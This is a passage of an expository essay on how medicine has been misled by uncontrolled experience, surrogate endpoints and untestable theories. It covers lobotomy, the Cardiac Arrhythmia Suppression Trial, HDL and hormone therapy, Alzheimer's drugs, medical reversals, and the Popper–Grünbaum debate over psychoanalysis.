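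American doctors performed about 5,000 lobotomies in 1949. The eventual totals are estimated at about 40,000 in the United States, 17,000 in Britain and 9,300 in Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. The three Scandinavian countries had the highest rate per capita, more than twice the American rate. Freeman's salesmanship therefore cannot be the main reason the operation spread, at least outside America.

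Crowding in asylums also helps explain why doctors accepted lobotomy. American state and county mental hospitals held about 559,000 patients at their peak in 1955, many of them in wards with very few doctors. The main alternatives were insulin comas and electrically induced convulsions, and Hilton notes that British psychiatrists continued to use insulin long after research had found much harm and no benefit. A superintendent with a thousand patients could see at once that a violent patient had become quiet, which was useful to the hospital but a poor substitute for the recovery that doctors claimed.

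Moniz shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine "for his discovery of the therapeutic value of leucotomy in certain psychoses". The prize committee had no controlled evidence of that value, although doctors by then knew how to get it. Kirby's group had run its trial 26 years before the prize, and in 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council had published a celebrated trial that randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to the antibiotic streptomycin or to bed rest alone.

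Critics of lobotomy were easy to find. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked that the operation was probably popular because it made patients easier to look after, and added that "killing them makes their custodial care still easier". The Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander interviewed patients' families, and one mother told him that her daughter was with her in body but that "her soul is in some way lost". The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950, partly because it conflicted with the officially favoured physiology of Ivan Pavlov. Freeman wrote openly about patients who became inert, tactless or childish and had to relearn ordinary habits. He considered these effects acceptable, and because he had already decided that the operation worked, he counted many such patients as successes.

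### Comparisons and the case for the defence

The largest British survey followed more than 9,000 patients who had a lobotomy between 1942 and 1954. It classed 41% as recovered or greatly improved, 28% as slightly improved, 25% as unchanged and 2% as worse. The other 4% had died. Even with so many patients, these figures cannot show what would have happened to them without surgery.

Some smaller studies did use control groups. In 1947 a team from Columbia University chose 48 patients at Greystone Park, another New Jersey hospital, and operated on 24 of them. The surgeons removed selected pieces of the frontal cortex instead of cutting the fibres beneath it, so the study tested a related operation rather than lobotomy itself. With only 24 patients in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points in recovery rates.

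The Toronto neurosurgeon Kenneth McKenzie, who had performed many lobotomies, and his colleague G. Kaczanowski published a better comparison in 1964. They matched 183 patients who had undergone the standard operation with 183 similar patients who had not. Five years later, about the same proportion of each group had left hospital. Matching is weaker than random allocation, and doctors may have chosen the most disturbed patients for surgery, which would make the operation look less effective than it was. New drugs also arrived during the five years and could have helped patients in both groups to leave. But if lobotomy had worked as well as its supporters believed, the operated group should still have had a higher discharge rate.

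The defenders of lobotomy had a better argument than Cotton's supporters. Many of their patients had been ill for years, so natural recovery was a less convincing explanation when one went home. Cutting the frontal lobes, unlike removing teeth, also had an obvious effect on behaviour. Some patients who had been in constant terror or had attacked everyone near them became calm enough to live with their families, and some families were grateful. Apart from lobotomy, a doctor in 1945 could offer such patients little but sedation, restraint and more years on a locked ward.

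The shortage of alternatives justifies trying lobotomy on a few desperate patients. It is a much weaker reason for operating on tens of thousands without finding out how many would have gone home without surgery, or how much those who went home had lost. Nor did the shortage prevent a trial. Hospitals had far more candidates than surgeons could treat, so they could have chosen the first patients by lot and compared them with those still waiting, without refusing anyone an operation they would otherwise have received. Lobotomy also destroys brain tissue, so patients who had it in 1950 could not undo it when a better treatment appeared.

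In 1952 the Paris psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker reported that chlorpromazine, a drug developed for use with anaesthetics, calmed psychotic patients without putting them to sleep. It went on sale in the United States in 1954, and lobotomy declined rapidly. The American Handbook of Psychiatry's *Physical Therapies of Schizophrenia* later described drugs as the preferred physical treatment and psychosurgery as a rare last resort. By the time McKenzie and Kaczanowski published their comparison, few psychiatrists still needed its results to decide whether to operate.

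## Treatments that improved a measurement and not the patient

By the 1980s drug companies routinely tested new drugs in controlled trials, a kind of test that Henry Cotton's operations would have failed. But a trial can measure the wrong thing. A company could show within weeks, in a few hundred patients, that a drug steadied the heartbeat. Showing that it prevented deaths took thousands of patients and several years, so doctors often relied on evidence about the heartbeat alone.

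The heartbeat was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. The reasoning is that the drug improves X, people with a better X live longer, and so the drug will make people live longer. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. X may be only a marker of the danger, as yellow fingers are a marker of smoking, and scrubbing the fingers does not prevent lung cancer. Or a worse X may itself cause deaths, but the drug also does something else that kills people.

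### Prentice's condition

The Seattle statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, worked out what a surrogate needs to do. It has to predict the outcome. And once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, S, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the risk:

P(death | S, treatment) = P(death | S)

Prentice stated this condition for death rates over time, with S as the whole history of the measurement. If it holds, a drug that does not change S does not change the number of deaths either. In the simplest case, where S is either good or bad, a drug that moves patients from bad to good must save lives.

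Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group. Some have frequent extra heartbeats, which the drug suppresses in most patients.

| | Placebo | Drug, if Prentice's condition holds | Drug, if extra beats are only a marker | Drug, if it is also toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 800 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Their risk of death | 10% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Patients with few extra beats | 200 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
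| Their risk of death | 4% | 4% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Total deaths | 88 | 52 | 88 | 112 |

The drug has the same effect on the heartbeat in all three cases. If the condition holds, it saves 36 lives. If extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, the 600 patients whose beats it suppresses still have a 10% risk, and the drug saves no lives. In the last column, the drug adds six percentage points to everyone's risk, and 24 more people die. Even there, patients with few extra beats do better than patients with many, so a doctor who saw only treated patients would think the theory was confirmed.

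To check Prentice's condition, researchers need a trial that records deaths as well as the surrogate, which is the kind of trial they hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all. He allowed that evidence from one trial might extend to similar treatments, but a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure, for example, might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

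### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, report that these patients were about four times as likely to die. Sudden death often happens when the ventricles lose their rhythm altogether, so it was reasonable to suspect that the extra beats could trigger that loss of rhythm.

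Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra heartbeats very well. American regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias, but doctors also gave them to patients with few or no symptoms. In a survey conducted before the results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial came out, about half of the 252 cardiologists who replied said they would treat patients like those in the trial with some antiarrhythmic drug, although earlier trials had not shown that such drugs prevented deaths. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by 1989, and that advertisements had played down the known risk that the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms.

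The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded a trial that began enrolling patients in June 1987. All had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and a newer one, moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first publication, states that 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed this stage by the end of March 1989. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.

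This selection gave the theory its best chance. If the patients on the drugs did no better, nobody could say that the drugs had failed to suppress the extra beats.

The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and hoped to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths. They chose a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, partly because they thought a monitoring board would stop the trial well before anyone had proved harm. The independent board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman say its members did not expect to need the warning boundary.

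In September 1988 the board looked at early results for two groups labelled only X and Y. Group X had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients and group Y had 19 among 571. The board decided that 22 deaths were too few to act on and did not ask which group was taking the drugs (it was Y). The decision was more defensible than these counts make it look, because clinics had not yet reported some deaths. With those included, the count at that point was 10 in group X and 22 in group Y, which would not have crossed the warning boundary.

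By the following April the evidence was conclusive, and the board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide. The patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs had killed about one in 21 of the patients who took them. The final count was 63 deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. If all 200,000 Americans taking these drugs had been like the trial patients, the drugs would have killed about 9,400 of them in ten months. But many of those Americans were taking the drugs for other conditions, so nobody knows the true number.

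Moricizine still looked harmless, so the trial continued with that drug alone. In the original trial, every patient had taken a drug during the first two weeks. This time the investigators gave some patients a placebo from the start. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 patients not taking it. The board stopped the trial in July 1991. The original design had probably missed similar early deaths.

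Doctors' experience had misled them partly because patients whose extra beats respond to a drug tend to be healthier anyway. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) describes the placebo group's one-year death rate of 3.9% as low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, a doctor recalls making the unwelcome suggestion, as a resident, that tests of whether a drug could suppress an arrhythmia might only be identifying the patients who were likely to survive.

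The trial was stronger evidence against the treatment than against the theory behind it. Extra beats may be only a marker of a damaged heart, or suppressing them may help a little while the drugs do much more harm in other ways. Maloney points to beta blockers, which do prolong the lives of such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. That is consistent with the beats being only a marker but does not prove it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors applied the trial's warning too broadly, extending it to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered.

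### HDL cholesterol and hormones after the menopause

People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. People who inherit a shortage of a protein called CETP have high HDL, which suggested blocking the protein with a drug (Tall, 2007, *CETP inhibitors to increase HDL cholesterol levels*). In a trial of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, Pfizer's torcetrapib, which blocks CETP, raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by 25% (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*). But 93 patients taking torcetrapib died, against 59 taking placebo. Pfizer had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped the trial in December 2006, after about a year and a half.

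Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, so it might have been toxic for reasons unrelated to HDL. The blood pressure explanation is doubtful. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality. The lipid researcher Daniel Rader called it "tantalizing" that among patients on torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose most had the fewest cardiovascular events. But we would expect that pattern from the last column of the invented example, and it is weak evidence on whether raising HDL helps.

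The trial therefore refuted the claim that torcetrapib prevents heart disease but left open whether HDL does. A later drug, evacetrapib, was a better test of HDL's role because it lacked most of torcetrapib's side effects. In a trial of about 12,000 patients, it more than doubled HDL, yet 12.9% of patients taking it had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. HDL now looks much more like a marker of lower heart disease risk than a cause of it.

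Hormone therapy after the menopause seemed to protect against heart disease. Women who took hormones had roughly a third to a half less heart disease than women who did not, and oestrogen lowered LDL cholesterol and raised HDL. In the 1990s, hormones became some of the most commonly prescribed medicines in America. A trial published in 1998 tested them in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. Cholesterol changed as expected, with LDL 11% lower and HDL 10% higher than on placebo, but there were 172 heart attacks and coronary deaths among the women on hormones and 176 among those on placebo.

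The Women's Health Initiative, a much larger trial, gave combined oestrogen and progestin or a placebo to 16,608 mostly healthy women. Its organisers stopped this part in 2002, after about five years. For every 10,000 women taking hormones for a year, there were 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes and 8 more breast cancers, but 5 fewer hip fractures. The number of deaths was about the same in both groups. One likely explanation for the earlier results is that women who sought out hormones were younger, thinner and healthier to begin with. *The fallacy of using observational study to guide medical treatment* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) attributes this explanation to the physician Adam Cifu.

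The two trials overturned the practice of giving older women combined hormones to prevent heart disease. Hormones still relieve hot flushes, and the trials did not show that the risks are the same at 50 as at 70. The women in the larger trial were 63 on average. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from hormone products, partly because many women who take them for symptoms are younger than those in the trials.

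### How often trials contradict established practice

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how common such failures are. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) were "medical reversals", meaning the practice turned out to be no better than a lesser or older alternative. Another 138 (38%) upheld the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

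In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search to 3,017 randomised trials from leading journals. They dropped 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews had contradicted, which left 396. They report this as 13% of all the trials, but it is 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice. They did not count upheld practices separately from inconclusive results. A similar survey of leading cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found only 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

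Some reversals involved surrogate measurements, though many did not. For example, pumping chemotherapy directly into the liver shrinks more tumours than ordinary infusions do in patients whose bowel cancer has spread there. But in a trial of 290 such patients, median survival was 14.7 months with the liver treatment and 14.8 months with ordinary infusions.

These percentages don't measure how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers mostly test practices they doubt. Nobody runs a trial of whether to set a broken leg. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 practices are well supported and 5% of them are wrong, while the other 100 are doubtful and 40% of them are wrong. Researchers who test only the doubtful ones will contradict 40% of what they test, although only 8.5% of all practices are wrong. The percentages could also be too low, because doctors may never test a false belief if they are sure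 enough of it.

Journals also select what they publish. In the survey by Prasad and colleagues, 77% of the articles on new practices favoured them, twice the share of articles on established practices that upheld them. Editors and researchers are probably more interested in new treatments that work and old ones that fail, though new treatments might really be that good. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also agreed, when reviewers raised the issue, that "established" was a loose category, covering everything from some use to nearly total use.

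The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a different problem in *How to think about medical reversals* (2019). A trial can count as a reversal merely because its result was not statistically significant, even if it suggested a benefit. One of the 396 reversals is breast screening for women in their forties. In the trial behind it, women who were offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a plausible range from 34% fewer to 4% more. That result weakly supports screening and is hardly evidence that it fails. Still, systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, and those are fairly solid cases of doctors using something that was no better than a lesser alternative.

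### Surrogates that worked, and the cost of waiting

Blood pressure has been a much more reliable guide than extra heartbeats to whether a treatment helps patients. In 1967 American researchers reported a trial of 143 men with very high blood pressure. Of these men, 27 on placebo had serious complications, compared with 2 on treatment. Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 later trials in 2016 and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg reduced strokes by about 27% and deaths by about 13%. These trials covered several families of drugs that work in different ways, so the benefit probably comes from the lower pressure itself. Prentice's warning about particular treatments still applies. In 2000 the organisers of a large American trial stopped giving patients the drug doxazosin because about twice as many patients developed heart failure on it as on an older drug, although their blood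 pressure was only slightly higher.

HIV researchers tried two surrogate measurements. Zidovudine raised patients' counts of the immune cells that the virus destroys, but in a trial of 1,749 people without symptoms, those who started it immediately were no more likely to be alive after three years than those who waited. The amount of virus in the blood predicted patients' outcomes better. In a 1997 trial, adding a third drug reduced the amount of virus much further and roughly halved the number of patients who developed AIDS or died. American deaths from HIV fell by nearly half in one year as such combinations came into use. Regulators then approved further drugs because the drugs suppressed the virus, without waiting for data on deaths.

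Regulators were surely right to approve new antiviral drugs without waiting for survival data. An effective treatment already existed, so a trial large enough to show a difference in deaths would have taken years, while patients whose virus had become resistant to the older drugs were dying. Requiring survival data for every drug would in practice have meant rejecting drugs that worked. But early approval also let through some drugs that failed. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under its faster procedure and withdrew that approval in 2011, after further trials found that patients did not live longer.

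### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The dispute over surrogates is now sharpest in Alzheimer's disease. Patients' brains contain plaques of a protein called amyloid, and rare mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life. That makes amyloid a better candidate for a cause than HDL was. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it removed plaques, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Only one of two identical trials had shown a benefit, and none of the agency's eleven outside advisers would accept that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Biogen, the drug's maker, abandoned it in 2024.

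Later drugs did better. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease, lecanemab removed most of the amyloid. Over 18 months, patients taking it worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 for those on placebo. About 13% of patients on lecanemab had brain swelling, usually without symptoms, compared with 2% on placebo. Donanemab had a similar benefit but caused more swelling. Gantenerumab removed somewhat less amyloid and had no clear effect on symptoms in two trials.

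Removing amyloid seems to slow the disease, but its removal is a poor guide to how much patients benefit. Critics argue that half a point is too small a difference for patients or their families to notice. Supporters reply that a slower decline adds up over the years, and that treatment may need to start before symptoms do, because amyloid may set off damage that then continues without it. Official bodies disagree too. The European Union approved both lecanemab and donanemab in 2025 for patients at lower genetic risk of brain swelling, while draft guidance for the English health service that June advised against paying for either.

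The evidence that the benefit grows over time is weaker than the evidence from the original trials. In 2025 Eli Lilly reported that people who had taken donanemab for three years scored 1.2 points better than similar people who had not. But the comparison group came from a separate study, because by then everyone in the trial had been offered the drug. The patients who stayed on it may have been healthier or more determined.

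Surrogates other than amyloid have also failed to predict whether an Alzheimer's treatment would help patients. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced the results of two trials of semaglutide, its diabetes and obesity drug, in about 3,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Semaglutide improved biological markers of the disease but did not slow its progress.

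## Psychoanalysis and theories that can explain any outcome

Novo Nordisk decided before its trials what would count as failure, so the trials could show that semaglutide had failed. Psychoanalysts seldom decided in advance what would count against their theory. Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, developed psychoanalysis from the 1890s as both a theory of the mind and a treatment for neuroses such as hysteria, phobias and obsessions. Most of his evidence came from what patients said during treatment, and critics complained that analysts could treat almost anything a patient said as support for the theory.

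### How analysts read a patient's "yes" and "no"

Freud believed that people push painful wishes and memories out of consciousness, especially sexual ones from early childhood. He called this repression. He thought the repressed material returns in disguise, as symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue, and that patients recover by becoming conscious of it. But he also thought that patients unknowingly struggle to keep it hidden, which he called resistance. A patient might show resistance by falling silent or by rejecting what the analyst said.

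Analysts interpreted single items, such as a dream, and also offered what Freud called constructions, which filled in part of the patient's forgotten childhood. An analyst might tell a patient that he had believed his mother was his alone until another baby arrived, and that his mixed feelings about her began then.

In "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), reprinted in Lewkowicz, Bokanowski and Pragier's *On Freud's Constructions in Analysis*, Freud answered a scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". The scientist's complaint was that analysts considered themselves right whether a patient accepted or rejected an interpretation, because they treated rejection as resistance.

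Freud admitted that a patient's "no" seldom made him give up an interpretation, but said he did not count it as support. He thought a "no" was compatible with a correct construction and usually meant that the construction was incomplete. He also distrusted a plain "yes", because a patient might agree in order to avoid going deeper. He relied instead on indirect confirmation, such as new memories that extended the construction, a mention of something similar to it, or the remark "I didn't ever think that", which he took to mean that the analyst was right about the unconscious. Freud held that patients typically did not react at all to a wrong construction, and that the analyst should admit the mistake if nothing further developed.

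This answer is better than the accusation suggests, because an analyst who followed it could discover that a construction was wrong. But it left the analyst a great deal of freedom, since Freud allowed that a missing reaction might only be delayed, and the analyst decided whether a later remark resembled the construction. The method also worked only if wrong constructions did not produce new memories. Freud thought critics had enormously exaggerated the danger of suggestion, and he wrote that he had never misled a patient in this way. Gagnon (1967) wrote that analysts commonly believed that incorrect constructions "fall on barren ground".

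### Popper's comparison with Einstein

In the essay *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) traced his doubts to 1919, when he was a student helping in Alfred Adler's clinics for children in Vienna. Adler, a former associate of Freud, explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to him a child who did not seem to fit this theory, and Adler immediately explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case must have made it thousand-and-one-fold.

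Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had redirected his impulses into something admirable, which Freud called sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Admirers thought it a strength that these theories always fitted, but Popper came to see it as a weakness.

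He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravity, which British astronomers tested during an eclipse that same year. According to the theory, starlight that grazes the Sun bends by an angle of

4GM / (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. The result is 1.75 arcseconds, about the apparent width of a small coin 2 km away. If light consisted of particles that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, the angle would be half as large. The astronomers could easily have found no bending, or the smaller amount. Two of their telescopes gave 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds.

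Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not hold the theory would have expected to fail. He considered a theory unscientific if no conceivable event could refute it. He thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become testable, and he was not claiming that they were wrong.

The eclipse was a messier test than Popper made it sound. A third telescope gave 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers rejected that result because the instrument had lost focus. They kept the theory and blamed an auxiliary assumption, as Duhem had said physicists always can. But others could check their excuse, and when astronomers remeasured that telescope's photographs with modern equipment in 1979, they got about 1.55 arcseconds, closer to Einstein's prediction.

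### Grünbaum's objection

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thought Popper had misidentified the fault in psychoanalysis. Grünbaum (2009), in *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis*, argues that Popper failed to imagine any behaviour that would contradict the theory and wrongly inferred that there was none. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, describes Grünbaum's objections to Popper's example of the drowning child. Grünbaum argued that a good theory of behaviour ought to explain both why some people drown children and why others rescue them, since both happen. He also argued that the Freudian explanations come easily only if analysts may assume whatever they like about each man's past, and that Popper had not shown that Freud's theory gave them more freedom to do this than physicists have.

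Freud also made claims that evidence could contradict, and he gave up some of them. In the 1890s he attributed hysteria to sexual abuse in childhood, but abandoned this view in 1897, partly because it implied an implausibly large number of abusers. In 1933 he accepted that the recurring dreams of traumatised soldiers were an exception to his theory of dreams. His claim that repressed homosexuality was a necessary cause of paranoia is also testable, because it implies that male paranoia should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. Grünbaum proposed a test of this kind, as he recalled in a letter to The New York Review of Books.

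One of Grünbaum's examples is less favourable to Freud. In 1915 Freud wrote about a young woman who believed that a man was persecuting her. She showed no sign of the homosexual attachment that his theory required, and Freud acknowledged that either the theory was wrong or she was not paranoid. After a second interview he decided that her original persecutor had been an older woman who stood for her mother, and he kept the theory. Freud had said what would refute the theory, but he also judged whether the case did so.

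The philosopher Frank Cioffi made a similar complaint about Freud's methods in general. He argued that Freud stated hypotheses narrowly until contrary evidence appeared and then broadened them, and that his procedures served to avoid refutation. Cioffi also pointed out that testability does not make a theory respectable, since astrology is testable and has failed. Grünbaum considered Cioffi's reading of Freud mistaken. In Simply Charly's *Testing Freud* (2010), he replied that he had never thought testability was enough, and that people should ask whether good evidence supports psychoanalysis rather than whether it deserves the name of science. This is the more useful question, and Grünbaum's answer was harsh. He thought analysts had influenced the memories, associations and agreement they then cited as evidence.

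### The tally argument

Freud had seen this problem. In a lecture of 1917 he imagined a listener objecting that analysts might be forcing their own ideas on their patients. He replied that a doctor could easily persuade a patient of a false theory, but that this would affect only the patient's intelligence and not the illness. The patient would overcome his conflicts only if the ideas he received "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum named the reasoning behind this reply the tally argument:

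1. A patient can overcome a neurosis only by gaining correct insight into its unconscious causes.
2. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient that insight.
3. This patient had psychoanalysis and overcame the neurosis.

Therefore, the analyst's explanation of the neurosis was correct.

The first premise implies that a patient who merely believes a false explanation will stay ill, so suggesting one cannot produce a cure. The second means that the patient could not have gained the insight some other way while the analyst was mistaken. A doctor can hope to observe the third. If all three are true, every cure is evidence for Freud's account of what caused the illness, however suggestible the patients were.

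Grünbaum admired the argument but thought it failed. The first two premises together imply that nobody overcomes a neurosis without psychoanalysis. But some patients recover with no treatment, as Freud conceded, and other therapies seemed to work at least as well as psychoanalysis. Patients might therefore be recovering because of attention and hope, as they would on a placebo. Some philosophers doubt that Freud relied on the tally argument as heavily as Grünbaum supposed, but without it analysts need another reason to think that a cure shows their explanation was true.

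In 1893 Freud and Josef Breuer had tried to rule out suggestion in a different way. They reported that each hysterical symptom disappeared when the patient recalled the event behind it, and argued that suggestion would have removed all the symptoms at once. Grünbaum replied that a doctor who searches for a separate memory behind each symptom may be suggesting a separate cure for each. After the 1893 report, Freud found that even his best results could vanish when his relationship with the patient went wrong.

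Even reliable memories would not have shown that a repressed wish caused neurosis. If every neurotic patient had repressed a certain wish, analysts would still have needed to know how many healthy people had repressed it too. Supporters of focal infection had similarly blamed infected teeth for disease without checking how common they were in healthy people.

### What probability adds

Evidence E supports a theory T only if E is more likely when T is true than when T is false. It follows that an observation and its opposite cannot both support the same theory. Our confidence before we look must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

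P(T) = P(T | E) × P(E) + P(T | not E) × P(not E)

If finding a piece of evidence would raise our confidence in a theory, not finding it must lower our confidence. Suppose an analyst thinks a construction (a conjecture about a patient's forgotten past) has a 50% chance of being right, and that patients say "yes" to 60% of right constructions and 40% of wrong ones. A "yes" then raises the chance to 60%, and a "no" lowers it to 40%. An analyst who would become more confident after either answer is making a mistake, because he could have become more confident without asking.

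Freud's stated rule avoids this mistake. The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers, again starting from a 50% chance that the construction is right. The last two columns show what happens if patients are more suggestible than Freud believed.

| Patient's response | If the construction is right | If it is wrong | Chance it is right after this response | If it is wrong and patients are suggestible | Chance it is right after this response |
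|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New memories that fit | 40% | 10% | 80% | 35% | 53% |
| Plain "yes" | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| "No" | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| No reaction | 10% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 40% |

A "no" leaves the chance that the construction is right at 50%, as Freud said it should. But the first row is misleading if wrong constructions also lead patients to produce fitting memories, because those memories are then almost worthless as evidence. In that case, after three independent responses of this kind, an analyst who relied on Freud's assumption would be 98% sure of a construction that had only a 60% chance of being right.

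Suggestion can produce memories. In 1995 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 people a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre as small children. About a quarter came to remember it at least partly. Nobody knows how often suggestion produced memories in Freud's patients, so it is unclear how reliable their memories were as evidence.

Popper rejected this way of measuring support, but it explains much of what bothered him about Adler. The chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, so no theory can make every one of them likely. Adler could explain both the murderer and the rescuer afterwards. But his theory gave no reason beforehand to expect one rather than the other, so explaining a thousand such cases supported it no more than explaining one.

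### American psychiatry after 1945

Psychoanalysis became especially powerful in the United States. Military psychiatrists had used its ideas to treat soldiers during the Second World War, and many young doctors then trained as analysts. By the early 1960s analysts headed more than half of the country's university departments of psychiatry.

Psychiatrists also acted on the theory in ways that would have been reckless if they had only been pursuing it as a hypothesis. Some told mothers that their coldness had caused their child's autism or schizophrenia. In 1979 Chestnut Lodge, a private hospital in Maryland, treated a severely depressed doctor named Rafael Osheroff with intensive psychotherapy and no antidepressants for about seven months, while his condition got worse. He then moved to another hospital, which gave him medication, and he improved within months.

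Drugs had been weakening the analysts' position since chlorpromazine arrived in 1954. In a trial published in 1968, the psychiatrist Philip May randomly assigned 228 patients with schizophrenia to five treatments at a California state hospital. About 95% of those given drugs alone improved enough to leave, compared with about 65% of those given psychotherapy alone, and adding psychotherapy to drugs made almost no difference. Analysts objected that inexperienced doctors had provided the therapy. The trial counted against the American psychiatrists who had extended psychoanalysis to patients with schizophrenia, but it was a poor test of Freud's theory, because Freud had said that psychoanalysis did not help such patients.

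Psychiatrists also often disagreed about diagnoses, and analysts cared more about a patient's hidden conflicts than about the exact name of the illness. Around 1970, researchers showed the same filmed interviews to American and British psychiatrists. For one patient, 69% of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, but only 2% of the British did. Such disagreement made it hard to compare treatments, and insurers disliked paying for long therapy when doctors could not agree on what they were treating.

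In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published a new diagnostic manual, the DSM-III, edited by Robert Spitzer. It defined most disorders by lists of symptoms and generally took no position on their causes. Analysts fought to keep the word "neurosis", which the manual kept only in brackets. Psychiatrists could now diagnose and treat patients without using Freud's theory, although the manual contained no evidence that the theory was false.

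### Whether the therapy works

Many therapists still practise psychodynamic therapy, which descends from psychoanalysis and is usually shorter. In *The Evidence-Base for Psychodynamic Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents*, Midgley, Mortimer and colleagues (2021) write that therapists who treat children were slow to test it. Critics cited in *Meta-epidemiological assessment and evaluation of certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* still complain of a lack of large randomised trials.

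The existing trials are fairly encouraging. In a Dutch trial published in 2013, researchers randomly assigned 341 adults with depression to 16 sessions of psychodynamic therapy or of cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change present habits of thought and behaviour. About 21% recovered with psychodynamic therapy and 24% with cognitive behavioural therapy. There was no clear difference between the two, and both rates were low. In 2015 researchers at London's Tavistock clinic reported a trial of 129 people whose depression had resisted other treatments. Two years after the therapy ended, 30% of those who received it were in at least partial remission, compared with 4% of those who received only the usual care. Some of that benefit may have come from 18 months of regular attention, which the other group did not get.

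In *Empirically supported psychodynamic psychotherapy for common mental disorders*, Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2022) planned a review of the evidence for psychodynamic therapy across several disorders. The results, published in 2023, favoured the therapy over control conditions for depression, anxiety, personality disorders and physical symptoms linked to distress. It did about as well as other established therapies.

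These results are evidence that the therapy helps people, but they hardly support Freud's account of why people become ill. *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* (2022) argues that researchers too often fail to distinguish testing whether a therapy works from testing the theory's explanation of why it works. If patients do equally well with a therapist who ignores repressed childhood wishes, insight into those wishes cannot be necessary for recovery.

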